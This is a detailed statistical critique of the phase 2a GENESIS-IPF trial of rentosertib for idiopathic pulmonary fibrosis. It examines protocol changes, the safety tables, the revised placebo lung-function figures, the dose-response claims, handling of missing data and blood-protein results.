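### Changes to the protocol

The registered protocol is version 4.0, dated February 2024, about eight months after the trial began. Insilico's amendments covered the sample size and the averaging of spirometry readings.

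The registry listed an expected enrolment of 70 in April 2024, and Insilico described 71 as the planned target when enrolment closed. Changing a trial's size partway through can bias the result only if somebody has seen the data by arm, because they could then stop when the drug happens to be ahead or add patients when it is behind. The registry entry mentions no early look at the data.

Averaging helps because a single FVC reading is noisy. Suppose a patient's readings typically stray 100 mL from the true value. The change between one reading at the start and one at the end would have a typical error of about 141 mL, since both readings add error. Averaging two independent readings at the start and two at the end reduces the typical error to 100 mL. In a trial of another IPF drug, pamrevlumab, the starting value was the mean of the readings from the last screening visit and day 1, according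 to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry.

This is a sensible way to reduce noise, as long as the same rule applies to every arm and nobody chooses it after seeing which rule favours the drug. Averaging readings from a single visit helps less, because a chest infection or a badly calibrated machine would affect them all.

### Adjusting for where patients started

The statistical plan, version 2.0, uses analysis of covariance to compare changes in FVC. This method estimates the effect of treatment while allowing for each patient's baseline, or starting value. In its simplest form, the model is:

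change in FVC = a + b × baseline FVC + t × treatment + error

Treatment is 1 for a patient on the drug and 0 for a patient on placebo, so t is the estimated effect of the drug. The number b measures how much the change tends to vary with a patient's starting value.

In an invented example, patients on a drug start with an average FVC of 2,600 mL and lose 10 mL, while patients on placebo start at 2,400 mL and lose 40 mL. The simple difference is 30 mL in the drug's favour. If patients within each arm lose an extra 5 mL for every 100 mL they start with, one would expect the drug arm to lose 10 mL more than the placebo arm, because it started 200 mL higher. It lost 30 mL less instead, so the adjusted effect is 40 mL.

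The adjustment can also shrink an effect. Someone who blows badly on day 1 will probably seem to improve by week 12, even if their lungs haven't changed. If one arm happens to include more of these patients, its average will rise for no medical reason, and analysis of covariance removes part of that rise. But adjusting for baseline FVC doesn't correct for every other difference between arms. If more patients in one arm were taking nintedanib, the model would also have to include background therapy to correct for that.

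### Filling in missing values

Some patients leave a trial early or miss a test, and the missing data matter more when each arm has only 17 or 18 people. Excluding these patients discards the data they did provide and can bias the result. Carrying their last reading forward assumes that their lungs stopped changing after that reading, which is a poor assumption in a disease that gets worse.

The plan uses multiple imputation instead. If a patient leaves after week 8, for example, the software uses the results of patients with similar earlier readings to generate a plausible week 12 value, with some random variation. It repeats this to make several complete copies of the data, each with a different value for that patient, and the statisticians analyse each copy separately.

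Suppose that five copies give treatment effects of 30, 36, 40, 44 and 50 mL, each with a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of 30 mL. The combined estimate is their average, 40 mL. Its standard error is slightly larger than 30 mL, because the five answers disagree:

√(30² + 1.2 × 58) ≈ 31 mL

Here 58 is the variance of the five estimates, and the factor of 1.2 accounts for using only five copies. Treating a single guess as a real measurement would leave out this extra uncertainty.

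The weakness of this imputation is that it assumes patients who leave resemble patients who stay and have similar recorded data. If patients leave because they are suddenly getting worse, the imputed values will be too high. In a phase 3 trial of pirfenidone, researchers tried several ways of handling missing values. Every analysis favoured the drug, but the method used for patients who had died markedly affected the size of the change in FVC.

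### Was the plan final before anyone saw the results?

Version 2.0 of the statistical plan is dated 6 September 2024, 29 days after the trial ended. That timing isn't improper in itself. THSTI's *Statistical Analysis Plan*, guidance from an Indian research institute, advises finalising the plan before analysing the data and before unblinding, when the statisticians learn which patients took the drug. Britain's Clinical Trials Toolkit also sets the deadline at unblinding. Staff often spend weeks after the last visit checking the data, and a team can finish its plan in that time without knowing any arm's results.

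The registry entry and PUMCH's statement don't give a date for unblinding, so they don't show that the plan came before it. Insilico released topline results on 12 November, more than nine weeks after the date on the plan, which left time for the analysis. But BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* described that release as the second positive announcement in two months. If the earlier one also came from GENESIS-IPF, somebody had probably seen results for each arm in September, soon after the date on the plan or before it.

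The order matters more than usual because the placebo arm's reported average change in FVC differs by 42 mL between the topline release and PUMCH's later statement. The dates of unblinding and of each analysis would help show whether anyone chose the method after seeing the results. Version 1.0 of the plan would also help. If Insilico finished that version while the trial was still blinded, and it already specified the same analysis of FVC, the late date on version 2.0 would matter much less.

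## How safe was the drug at each dose?

Most patients in every arm, including placebo, had some medical problem during the trial. But patients on rentosertib were more likely to have one that the investigators attributed to the capsules, and a third of those taking 60 mg a day stopped early. The rates of treatment-emergent events and the counts of all serious events below come from AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*.

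| Patients with at least one event | Placebo (17 patients) | 30 mg once daily (18) | 30 mg twice daily (18) | 60 mg once daily (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment-emergent event | 12 (70.6%) | 13 (72.2%) | 15 (83.3%) | 15 (83.3%) |
| Any serious event | 3 (17.6%) | 2 (11.1%) | 4 (22.2%) | 7 (38.9%) |
| Serious treatment-related event | 0 (0%) | 1 (5.6%) | 2 (11.1%) | 2 (11.1%) |
| Stopped early, for any reason | 2 (11.8%) | 2 (11.1%) | 6 (33.3%) | 6 (33.3%) |

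In a clinical trial, an event is "serious" if it kills or endangers the patient, leads to a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability. "Severe" describes only how intense a problem is, so a severe headache may not be serious. "Treatment-related" means that the investigator thought the capsules might have caused the event.

### Why similar overall rates can hide side effects

The first row of the table shows the trial's primary endpoint. Across the three rentosertib arms, 43 of 54 patients (79.6%) had a treatment-emergent event, compared with 70.6% on placebo. Insilico Medicine called the rates similar and said the trial had therefore met its primary endpoint.

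The gap is much larger for treatment-related events. These affected 29.4% of patients on placebo (5 of 17), while the rate in the rentosertib arms ranged from 50.0% (9 of 18) to 77.8% (14 of 18). Together, the rentosertib arms must have had 32 to 37 such patients out of 54, or 59% to 69%, which is 30 to 39 percentage points above placebo.

The two measures differ so much because the primary endpoint counts each patient at most once, whatever the cause of the event. A side effect therefore raises the percentage only if it occurs in a patient who would otherwise have had no event. If a patient would have had a cold anyway, diarrhoea caused by the drug doesn't change the percentage.

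Suppose that 70.6% of patients would have an event without the drug, and that the drug independently causes one in 30% of patients. The new rate would be:

70.6% + 0.30 × 29.4% ≈ 79.4%

Adverse events occurred in 79.6% of patients in the rentosertib arms, about nine points more than in the placebo arm. These "similar" rates are about what one would expect if the drug caused side effects in three patients out of ten, because most patients had adverse events even on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 15 points in rentosertib's favour to 33 points against it, so the rates are also compatible with a drug that causes no side effects.

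The period for counting events may also have narrowed the gap. In the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces, the count runs until 17 days after the end of treatment. If "end of treatment" means each patient's last dose, the investigators monitored patients who left early for less time, and the two arms taking 60 mg a day had the most such patients.

Whether an event counts as treatment-related depends on a doctor's opinion, which can be wrong. The investigators attributed events to treatment in five patients who were taking placebo. They didn't know who was on placebo, so they should have made this mistake about equally often in every arm. But diarrhoea or an abnormal liver test may have led them to guess that a patient was on the drug, which would somewhat exaggerate the difference between the drug and placebo arms.

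Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between placebo and the drug arm with the highest rate. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.007. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least this unusual would occur about seven times in 1,000. Picking the worst of three drug arms makes the result look stronger than it is, and the p-value for the arm with the lowest rate is about 0.31. Still, rentosertib probably causes side effects in a substantial share of patients, and the primary endpoint was poorly suited to detecting them.

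### Serious events and patients who stopped

Five patients on rentosertib and none on placebo had a serious event that the investigators linked to treatment. Because about three-quarters of the 71 patients were on rentosertib, all five would have been in that group about a quarter of the time by chance alone.

Buntz quotes the trial's authors as calling the rates of treatment-related serious events "low and comparable across treatment groups". That is a fair description of such small numbers, but it leaves out the serious events that the investigators attributed to other causes. Seven patients in the 60 mg once-daily arm had a serious event of any kind, compared with three on placebo. The investigators linked the events to treatment in only two of those seven patients. Chance could explain the difference between seven and three (p about 0.26), but readers who see only the treatment-related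 figures would miss it.

Early stopping follows the total daily dose more closely. Two patients stopped on placebo and two on 30 mg a day, while six stopped in each of the two arms taking 60 mg a day. Comparing the placebo and 30 mg groups with the two 60 mg groups (4 of 35 patients against 12 of 36) gives a p-value of about 0.045. Nobody planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive, but a harm that rises with the dose is more likely to come from the drug. These dropouts also make the lung-function results harder to interpret.

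Splitting the 60 mg daily dose in two didn't clearly make it safer. Taking 30 mg twice a day should produce lower peaks of drug in the blood than taking 60 mg at once, but the two arms had the same number of early stops and the same number of serious treatment-related events. If rentosertib caused these, total exposure may matter more than the peak. However, the twice-daily arm had fewer serious events overall (four, compared with seven), and with 18 patients in each arm, neither pattern is reliable.

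### The liver

Twelve patients withdrew because of adverse events, seven of them because of liver problems. Only two patients on placebo stopped early for any reason, so at least five of the seven must have been taking rentosertib.

Doctors usually detect this kind of damage with a blood test for alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells. A moderate rise often causes no symptoms and goes away when the patient stops the drug. Doctors worry more if bilirubin, a waste product that the liver removes from the blood, also rises, because the liver may be starting to fail. AJMC and Buntz give no ALT or bilirubin levels, so their reports don't show how severe the seven cases were.

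Four of the seven patients were also taking nintedanib, according to Buntz, and nintedanib can harm the liver. It may have caused some of these cases alone, or the two drugs together may have done more damage than either would separately. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require knowing how many patients in the trial took nintedanib.

If 24 of the 71 patients took nintedanib, 4 of those 24 (17%) withdrew because of liver problems, compared with 3 of the 47 who did not take it (6%), which would suggest that nintedanib played a part. If 41 patients took it, 4 of 41 and 3 of 30 withdrew, or 10% of each group, and nintedanib would seem to make no difference.

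Nintedanib may not fully explain the liver problems. Patients taking it could join only if their regimen had been stable for more than eight weeks. Because most of its liver problems appear in the first three months, some patients prone to them would have stopped taking it before the trial began. Three of the seven also weren't taking nintedanib at all, though they may have been on pirfenidone, which can also affect the liver.

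Patients in the placebo arm could also take nintedanib, which makes the arm a useful comparison, but a weak one because it had only 17 people. Even if all seven patients who withdrew because of liver problems were taking rentosertib, that would happen by chance about 13% of the time if the withdrawals were spread at random among the 71 patients.

It is therefore unproven that rentosertib harms the liver, but the evidence is strong enough to justify precautions. Doctors in any later trial would need to test patients' liver function often, especially in those taking nintedanib. A trial that randomised these patients separately could show whether the combination of the two drugs causes the liver problems. The inhaled form that Insilico is also developing might expose the liver to less of the drug.

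### Diarrhoea and low potassium

When Insilico first announced the results in November 2024, it gave no figures for the primary endpoint, as Fierce Biotech noted. It reported that the two most common drug-related events were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, each at 14.8%. PUMCH later gave the same percentages. This equals 8 of the 54 patients on rentosertib, since no whole number of patients out of 71 gives 14.8%.

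Combining the arms hides any effect of dose. If all eight cases of diarrhoea occurred in patients taking 60 mg a day, the rate would be 22% at that dose and zero at 30 mg. The liver figure may also be too low. AJMC lists "abnormal hepatic function" and raised ALT separately, so a patient whose only recorded problem was a raised ALT might not be counted.

In the main trials of nintedanib, another IPF drug, 61.5% of patients on the drug had diarrhoea, compared with 17.9% on placebo, according to *Pharmacological Interactions of Nintedanib and Pirfenidone in Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Rentosertib's rate of 14.8% is not directly comparable, because the nintedanib trials ran for a year and counted diarrhoea from any cause, while the rentosertib figure covers 12 weeks and only the cases that investigators blamed on the drug. Some patients would also take both drugs, and those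 who already have diarrhoea on nintedanib could find another cause of it hard to bear.

AJMC lists low potassium (hypokalaemia) first among the most common treatment-emergent events, but PUMCH's statement doesn't mention it, probably because the investigators attributed many cases to other causes. Diarrhoea and some common medicines for high blood pressure and heart failure remove potassium from the body, so low potassium could be an indirect effect of rentosertib or unrelated to it.

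A small drop in potassium is usually harmless and easy to treat with supplements, but a large one weakens the muscles and can disturb the heart's rhythm. The trial excluded people with abnormal electrocardiograms, so it gives little information about the patients for whom low potassium would be most dangerous.

Novara and colleagues describe liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium in this trial as "rare". On drug labels, "rare" usually means that a side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, and "very common" means more than 1 in 10. Diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, at 14.8%, would be very common.

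### Acute exacerbations

Three of the 18 patients on 60 mg once daily had an acute exacerbation, compared with one of the 17 on placebo. Because exacerbations are often fatal, a drug that caused them could do more harm than good even if it improved FVC.

If the drug had no effect on exacerbations, the same four patients would have had one on either treatment, and only chance would determine how they were split between the arms. There are 52,360 ways to choose four patients from 35. In 16,932 of them (32%), at least three of the four are in the 60 mg arm. In another 14,620 (28%), at least three are in the placebo arm, a split at least as uneven in the other direction. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time, which is the p-value from Fisher's exact test.

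The result doesn't show that the drug is safe, either. The risk of an exacerbation was 16.7% on 60 mg once daily and 5.9% on placebo, a ratio of 2.8. An approximate 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.3 to 25, so the data are compatible with a drug that prevents about two-thirds of exacerbations and with one that increases them 25-fold. With one exacerbation on placebo, the 60 mg arm would have needed seven among its 18 patients for the p-value to fall below 0.05. A sensible safety committee would have considered stopping the trial well before then.

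An even split between the drug and placebo groups wouldn't have settled the question. In a phase 2a trial of bexotegrast, another experimental IPF drug, 7% of patients on the drug and 10% on placebo had IPF-related side effects, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Pliant discontinues Phase 2b/3 trial of IPF treatment bexotegrast*. Its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, later had to stop a larger trial because such events were imbalanced between the two groups, Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events* reported.

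### Harms that the trial could have missed

Some side effects may not have appeared in the trial. If a harm affects a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of n treated patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases (the "rule of three").

A harm that none of the 54 patients on rentosertib had could still affect as many as 1 patient in 18 (3/54, the approximate 95% upper limit). Ruling out a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would take about 3,000 treated patients without a case.

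The limit is weaker for any single dose. Only 18 people took 60 mg once daily, so the same rule gives a limit of 1 in 6. Only 12 of them completed treatment, so the limit is about 1 in 4 for a harm that appears only towards the end of the 12 weeks. The trial data can't set a limit for a harm that takes six months to develop, because nobody took the drug that long.

### The company's and the hospital's case

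Of the 54 patients on rentosertib, 13 (24%) had a serious adverse event, and five (9%) had one that the investigators linked to treatment. PUMCH says that patients tolerated every dose well and that there were "no serious safety issues", which is hard to reconcile with the five treatment-linked cases. Insilico more cautiously calls the drug's safety "manageable", but it also describes serious adverse events as "rare", and neither 24% nor 9% is rare in the ordinary sense.

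Their case rests mainly on Insilico's statement that most of the adverse events were mild to moderate and that all of them resolved after patients stopped taking the drug. A raised liver enzyme that returns to normal is far less worrying than permanent damage. Patients with a fatal disease may also accept side effects that would be intolerable in a drug for hay fever, as they already do with nintedanib. *The safety of nintedanib for the treatment of interstitial lung disease* pooled six trials with 2,583 patients and found that the odds of stopping because of an adverse event were 1.73 times as high on the drug as on placebo.

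Recovery after stopping a drug is good for the patient, but it is also one sign that the drug caused the problem. It is less reassuring for a medicine that people need to take for years, because a patient who has to stop also loses any benefit. A lower dose might avoid some of these problems. In the 30 mg once-daily arm, the numbers of serious events and early stops were close to those on placebo. But Insilico reports the largest average gain in FVC at 60 mg once daily, and at that dose seven of 18 patients had a serious event and six stopped early.

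## Did patients' lung function improve?

After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 mg of rentosertib once daily could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less. Insilico Medicine gave figures for all four trial groups in May 2025, when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong.

| Arm | Average change in FVC, mL (standard deviation) | Approximate 95% confidence interval, mL | Adjusted difference from placebo, mL (standard error) | p-value |
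|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | −20.3 (183.0) | −122 to +81 | | |
| 30 mg once daily | −27.0 (113.7) | −88 to +34 | −16.0 (62.6) | 0.80 |
| 30 mg twice daily | +19.7 (141.8) | −70 to +110 | +27.6 (63.5) | 0.66 |
| 60 mg once daily | +98.4 (141.1) | +9 to +188 | +97.4 (69.7) | 0.16 |

The standard deviation measures how much individual patients' changes varied around the average. The confidence intervals are calculated from those standard deviations and are not Insilico's own figures. They assume that only patients who finished treatment had a reading at week 12 (15 on placebo, 16 on 30 mg once daily and 12 in each of the other arms). If all 18 patients on 60 mg once daily had a reading, the interval for that arm would narrow to between +28 and +169 mL.

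In either case the interval for 60 mg once daily lies above zero, so FVC in that arm probably rose. But FVC can rise without a drug effect, for instance because patients get better at the test. Comparing the arm with placebo accounts for this, and that comparison is much less certain. The adjusted difference of 97.4 mL has a p-value of 0.16, and the data are compatible with effects from a 39 mL disadvantage to a 234 mL benefit.

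Subtracting one average from the other gives a larger difference, 118.7 mL. The adjusted figures for the two lower doses are also worse than simple subtraction gives, by 9 and 12 mL. All three comparisons use the same placebo arm, so the model's estimate for placebo is probably somewhat better than the raw average.

FVC did not rise in every patient on the best dose. If patients' changes followed a bell curve, an average gain of 98.4 mL with a standard deviation of 141 mL would mean that about a quarter of them ended with a lower FVC than they started with.

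FVC as a percentage of the predicted value rose by 3.05 percentage points on 60 mg once daily and by 0.65 on 30 mg twice daily. It fell by 0.67 points on 30 mg once daily and by 0.57 on placebo. These figures come from the same breathing tests as the first result, so they are not separate evidence in the drug's favour.

### Why there are two figures for placebo

Fierce Biotech reported that the average loss on placebo was 62.3 mL in Insilico's topline results of November 2024. By May 2025, the reported loss was 20.3 mL. The average gain on 60 mg once daily was 98.4 mL both times, so the simple difference between the two arms fell from 160.7 to 118.7 mL.

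One patient probably accounts for the change. The chart in Insilico Medicine's June 2025 release has a panel that leaves out two people, one on placebo and one on 30 mg once daily. Their FVC had differed by more than 600 mL between screening and day 1, before they took any capsules. Kasianov (2025), in *AI-Designed Drug Reaches Clinical Validation*, describes this panel as a supplementary one from Insilico. Suppose that the topline analysis left out the same placebo patient, and that the average covered 17 patients with that person and 16 without. The patient's change in FVC must then have been:

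17 × (−20.3) − 16 × (−62.3) ≈ +652 mL

This is an inference from the two averages. Neither the listing application nor the June release explains why the placebo figure changed.

Several details fit this explanation, though. People with stable IPF don't gain or lose 600 mL of lung volume between two visits, so one of the early readings was almost certainly wrong. If the patient blew badly on day 1 and normally at week 12, the result would look like a gain of about 600 mL. The placebo arm also has the widest spread of the four, as one would expect if it contained an extreme value. Neither of the two people was on 60 mg once daily, which would explain why that arm's average stayed exactly the same, whereas a new statistical method would probably have changed it at least slightly.

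The percent-predicted figures are another check. GEN reported a topline loss of 1.84 points on placebo, while the listing application reported a loss of 0.57. By the same arithmetic, the missing patient gained about 20 points. If 652 mL is 20% of that patient's predicted FVC, the predicted value is about 3,300 mL, which is ordinary for an older adult.

The average could include fewer than 17 patients, since only 15 people on placebo finished treatment. If the number fell from 15 to 14, the missing person's gain would be about 570 mL. This fits the standard deviations better, because it leaves the other 14 patients with a standard deviation of 87 mL. A gain of 652 mL would leave the other 16 with a standard deviation of only 61 mL, roughly half that of any drug arm.

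There is a reasonable case for leaving the patient out. The 600 mL rule uses only readings from before treatment, so it doesn't select people by how they responded, and a false gain of 600 mL makes placebo look better than it was. But a company that sets such a rule after seeing the results can choose a cut-off that helps its drug. Insilico's listing application mentions results "after excluding outliers" without defining an outlier, and neither Fierce Biotech nor GEN mentions any exclusion when reporting the topline figures. Insilico was right to include every patient in its main analysis and show the exclusion separately.

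It might be better to keep the patient and average the two early readings. If the day 1 reading was 600 mL too low, this would raise the patient's starting value by 300 mL and change the placebo arm's average loss to about 40 mL. FIBRONEER-IPF, the large nerandomilast trial, implies a loss of 35 to 40 mL over 12 weeks on placebo. So the placebo patients in GENESIS-IPF probably declined at about the usual rate, and the published figure of 20.3 mL somewhat understates their loss.

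### Did higher doses work better?

In the listing application, Insilico Medicine describes "a clear and consistent dose-dependent response" in FVC. Lobo reports in *IPF treatment ISM001-055 safe, improves lung function, data show* that Zhavoronkov said the company hadn't expected such a clear signal after so short a trial. In a 2026 release, the company still refers to "dose-dependent efficacy improvements".

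The averages don't rise steadily from placebo to the highest dose. This matters because a steady rise would be harder to attribute to chance than a good result in one arm. Patients on 30 mg once daily lost 27.0 mL, slightly more than the 20.3 mL lost on placebo, so GEN's report that all doses improved FVC doesn't match the later figures. The choice of placebo figure may have contributed to the confusion, since the 30 mg once-daily result is 35 mL better than a placebo loss of 62.3 mL but 7 mL worse than a loss of 20.3 mL.

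The two arms that took 60 mg a day also differed. Patients who took it in one dose gained 98.4 mL, and those who split it into two doses gained 19.7 mL. Six patients stopped early in each arm, so early withdrawals don't obviously explain the gap. Chance could explain it, because with about 12 readings per arm and this much variation between patients, two identical treatments would differ by at least 79 mL about one time in five.

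An approximate trend test across all four arms, based on the published averages and standard deviations and the number of patients who finished, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for a rise in FVC with total daily dose. Ranking the arms in the order that suits Insilico's claim, with 60 mg once daily above 30 mg twice daily, lowers the p-value to about 0.03. This gives the claim some support, but nearly all of it comes from the 60 mg once-daily arm. Without those patients, the p-value for total daily dose rises to about 0.5. The dose pattern therefore mostly reflects the good result in that one arm and adds little independent evidence.

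#### Could blood levels explain the gap?

Taking 30 mg twice daily should give about the same total exposure as taking 60 mg once daily, but a different peak. With a half-life of 10 hours, the peak would be about 1.4 times as high on 30 mg twice daily as on 30 mg once daily, and about twice as high on 60 mg once daily. The three regimens rank in the same order on FVC, so an effect that depends on the peak could in principle produce those results.

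The lowest dose is hard to explain by peak drug level. Its peak of 1 gave no benefit over placebo, while a peak of 1.4 gave a gain of 40 mL over placebo and a peak of 2 gave nearly 120 mL. The drug would have to do nothing below some threshold and then quickly become more effective as the peak rose. Thresholds do occur in pharmacology, and rentosertib has to compete with ATP to bind the enzyme, so a low concentration might achieve little.

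But rentosertib binds to TNIK reversibly, so the enzyme should recover as the drug leaves the blood. Scarring is slow and goes on all day. One would normally expect a steady level of such a drug to work at least as well as a high peak followed by a deep trough, and taking 30 mg twice a day gives the steadier level.

The investigators could use the trial's blood samples to check whether patients with higher peak drug levels gained more FVC, including within a single arm. Until such an analysis shows that they did, chance is the simpler explanation for the difference between the two schedules. If the schedules work equally well, the best estimate for 60 mg a day is the average of the two arms, a gain of about 59 mL. That is 79 mL better than placebo, or about two-thirds of the once-daily arm's advantage over placebo.

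### Patients with and without background therapy

The largest gain cited for rentosertib, 188 mL (187.8 mL before rounding), applies only to patients on 60 mg once daily who weren't also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. Patients in the same arm who were taking one of those drugs had no significant change. *ERS Congress 2025*, a summary of research from a European lung conference, wrongly gives 188 mL as the average for "the treatment group", compared with a loss of 20 mL on placebo.

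The averages suggest that only a few patients were in each group. If patients on background therapy had no change, just over half of the arm must have been without it for the overall average to be 98.4 mL. Among the 12 patients who finished treatment, that would be about six with an antifibrotic and six without. A small average gain or loss in the patients on background therapy would shift these estimates by one or two people.

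Rentosertib might really work less well alongside an antifibrotic. Pirfenidone roughly halved the level of nerandomilast in patients' blood in FIBRONEER-IPF. If it did the same to rentosertib, a patient taking 60 mg would have the exposure of someone taking 30 mg, the dose that did no better than placebo. Nintedanib would need a different explanation, since it didn't lower nerandomilast levels in this way. The drugs might instead block overlapping signals, so that adding a second one achieves less. But in the mouse experiments, rentosertib and pirfenidone worked better together than alone.

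Differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the whole gap. People on antifibrotics often have more advanced disease, but in the placebo arm of FIBRONEER-IPF they lost at most 48 mL a year more than people on neither drug, or about 11 mL over 12 weeks.

Chance is harder to dismiss. With six patients in each group, a gap of around 180 mL would have a p-value of roughly 0.02, which would be fairly impressive if this were the only way to divide the patients. But researchers can also divide them by age, sex, severity or the particular antifibrotic, and can do so in each of three drug arms. Some of those splits will show striking differences even if the drug works equally well in everyone. A single faulty reading also shifts the average far more in a group this small. An error of 600 mL, like the one that probably affected the placebo arm, would move the average of six patients by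 100 mL.

The lack of a significant change is also weak evidence that rentosertib failed in patients on background therapy. With only six people and the variation seen in this arm, an average gain of 100 mL could easily fall short of statistical significance. The subgroup result justifies looking for an interaction between rentosertib and background therapy in a larger trial, especially since many future patients would want to take both, but it is a poor basis for expecting a gain of 188 mL in anyone.

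### How patients who left early could change the result

Six of the 18 patients on 60 mg once daily stopped treatment early. Insilico reports FVC for the "intention-to-treat" population, which normally means every patient randomly assigned to the arm, but a patient who missed the week 12 test has no measured value for that week. Kasianov describes the panel of unadjusted results as "observed changes", so the average gain of 98.4 mL probably comes mainly from the 12 patients who stayed on treatment.

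The table takes 98.4 mL as the average for those 12 and adds different assumptions about the other six.

| Average change in the six who stopped early | Average for all 18 patients |
|---|---|
| +98.4 mL, the same as those who stayed | +98.4 mL |
| −20.3 mL, the same as placebo | +58.8 mL |
| −100 mL | +32.3 mL |
| −258 mL | −20.3 mL, the same as placebo |

Insilico's multiple imputation assumes that patients who left the trial would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed, which statisticians call "missing at random". In the simplest case, where the model uses only a patient's arm and early readings, the estimate is close to the first row of the table.

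The accuracy of the assumption depends on why patients left the trial. Most withdrew after side effects, often liver problems, and there is no obvious reason for someone with a raised liver enzyme to have unusually bad lungs, so the assumption is reasonable for these patients until the day they stopped taking rentosertib. After that, they would probably have lost any benefit and begun to decline like patients on placebo. The second row may therefore be closer to the result of prescribing 60 mg a day to a group of patients, whereas the first is closer to what would happen if everyone could tolerate that dose.

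Three patients in this arm had an acute exacerbation. In a worse case, all three were among the six who left, and each lost 500 mL. If the other three who left did as well as placebo patients, the whole arm would have lost an average of 21 mL, and its entire advantage over placebo would be gone. This scenario is pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on a few patients whose lung function may not have been measured at week 12.

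The same problem affects the arm taking 30 mg twice daily, where six patients also stopped. One patient in that arm died, according to Insilico Medicine, and the investigators judged the death unrelated to the drug. Imputing an ordinary FVC for someone who has died hides the worst outcome a patient can have. Such problems matter less in a trial as large as the one analysed in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Change in FVC in a Phase 3 Trial*, which tested pirfenidone in 555 patients. In the rentosertib trial, they leave the results uncertain for a third of the patients in the most important arm.

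Readings taken after patients stopped treatment would help a great deal, if the investigators have them. So would a "tipping-point" analysis, which makes the imputed results steadily worse until the drug's advantage disappears. The last row of the table is a crude version of this. By this estimate, the six patients would have needed to lose an average of 258 mL each for the arm to do no better than placebo, which is well beyond normal decline over 12 weeks. Missing data alone are therefore unlikely to have created the whole gain, though they could easily have inflated it.

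### Gas transfer, walking and cough

If rentosertib improves the lungs, we might expect other measures to improve too. Insilico Medicine gives the following adjusted differences from placebo, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number favours the drug.

| Measure | 30 mg once daily | 30 mg twice daily | 60 mg once daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas transfer (DLCO), points of percent predicted | +2.0 (2.8) | −3.5 (3.0) | +2.5 (3.8) |
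| Six-minute walk, metres | +24.0 (18.1) | 0.0 (17.7) | −8.0 (20.1) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the lowest p-value is about 0.19. The DLCO result for 60 mg once daily is slightly favourable, but 30 mg once daily did almost as well, and 60 mg a day split into two doses did worst. The standard errors are too large to rule out either a worthwhile benefit or some harm.

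The walking results were in the opposite order to the FVC results. Before adjustment, the average distance walked was unchanged at week 12 on 30 mg once daily, and had fallen by 6 metres on 30 mg twice daily, 12 metres on placebo and 17 metres on 60 mg once daily. Insilico acknowledges an "apparent dose-dependent decline" but calls the results inconclusive, because the standard deviations are large compared with the averages and training and staff can affect how far a patient walks.

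This is a fair reading of the walking test, but much of it also applies to FVC. The standard deviations for FVC are larger than the average changes in every arm, and FVC also depends on effort and coaching. Insilico dismisses the unfavourable ordering of the walking results as noise but treats the favourable ordering of the FVC results as evidence. Giving FVC more weight is partly justified, because it measures scarring more directly and the difference at the top dose is larger relative to its error. Even so, the walking results suggest that four small arms can fall into order by chance.

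The evidence on cough is harder to interpret because the two accounts differ in tone. The Leicester Cough Questionnaire runs from 3 to 21, and a higher score means that cough interferes less with daily life. Fierce Biotech reported that in the topline results, patients on 60 mg once daily improved by two points compared with placebo, while the other two doses brought no meaningful improvement. Many patients would notice a two-point improvement. In its listing application six months later, Insilico describes the changes in every group as "relatively small" and reports no dose-dependent improvement, though it still says that 60 mg once daily had the best result. The application gives no cough scores or standard errors, so the two-point difference is weak evidence of a benefit.

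FEV1, the volume a patient can blow out in the first second, was part of the eligibility test, but the trial's original ClinicalTrials.gov entry doesn't list it as an outcome. It would have added little, because it is measured in the same breath as FVC and usually rises and falls with it in people with scarred lungs. Gas transfer, cough and walking distance were planned secondary endpoints in 2023. Syfrah's copy of the entry from December 2025, after Insilico had posted its results, lists only the four versions of FVC as secondary endpoints.

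## What did the blood proteins and lung scans add?

Blood samples from the trial suggest that rentosertib changed the levels of several proteins involved in scarring and inflammation, as might be expected of a drug that blocks TNIK. The published scan analysis describes only the patients' condition before treatment. In September 2026, Insilico reported that the drug had lowered patients' "biological age", though a change in their lung disease could produce the same result.

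This evidence comes from the same 71 patients as the FVC results, so it doesn't replicate the trial. If the 60 mg once-daily arm happened to include people whose disease was temporarily stable, that could have improved all three measures: FVC, blood proteins and predicted age.

### Measuring thousands of proteins

Of the 71 patients, 42 agreed to have their blood proteins profiled, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. They gave samples at the start and at weeks 2, 4 and 12, and the researchers measured 2,841 proteins with a test made by Olink. For each protein, the test uses two antibodies that each carry a short piece of DNA. When both attach to the same protein, the DNA pieces join, and a machine counts the joined strands.

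The protein results are on a relative scale, where a rise of one unit means roughly twice as much protein. Researchers can use the scale to compare a patient's later samples with the first, or one trial arm with another, but it doesn't give a protein's actual concentration.

The 42 patients weren't chosen at random. Sixteen people in the trial stopped treatment early, and those who left before week 12 were less likely to give a final sample. So the protein results may mainly describe people who could tolerate the drug.

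### The four reported proteins

Springer Nature Communities carries Insilico's account of COL1A1 and IL-10, and Kasianov adds MMP10 and FAP.

| Protein | What it does | Change on rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| COL1A1 | Forms part of type I collagen, the main collagen in scars | Fell in all three drug arms, most at 60 mg once daily |
| MMP10 | Breaks down material between cells, which the body does when it remodels tissue | Fell |
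| FAP | Cuts collagen; activated fibroblasts carry it on their surface | Fell |
| IL-10 | Restrains inflammation | Rose at 60 mg |

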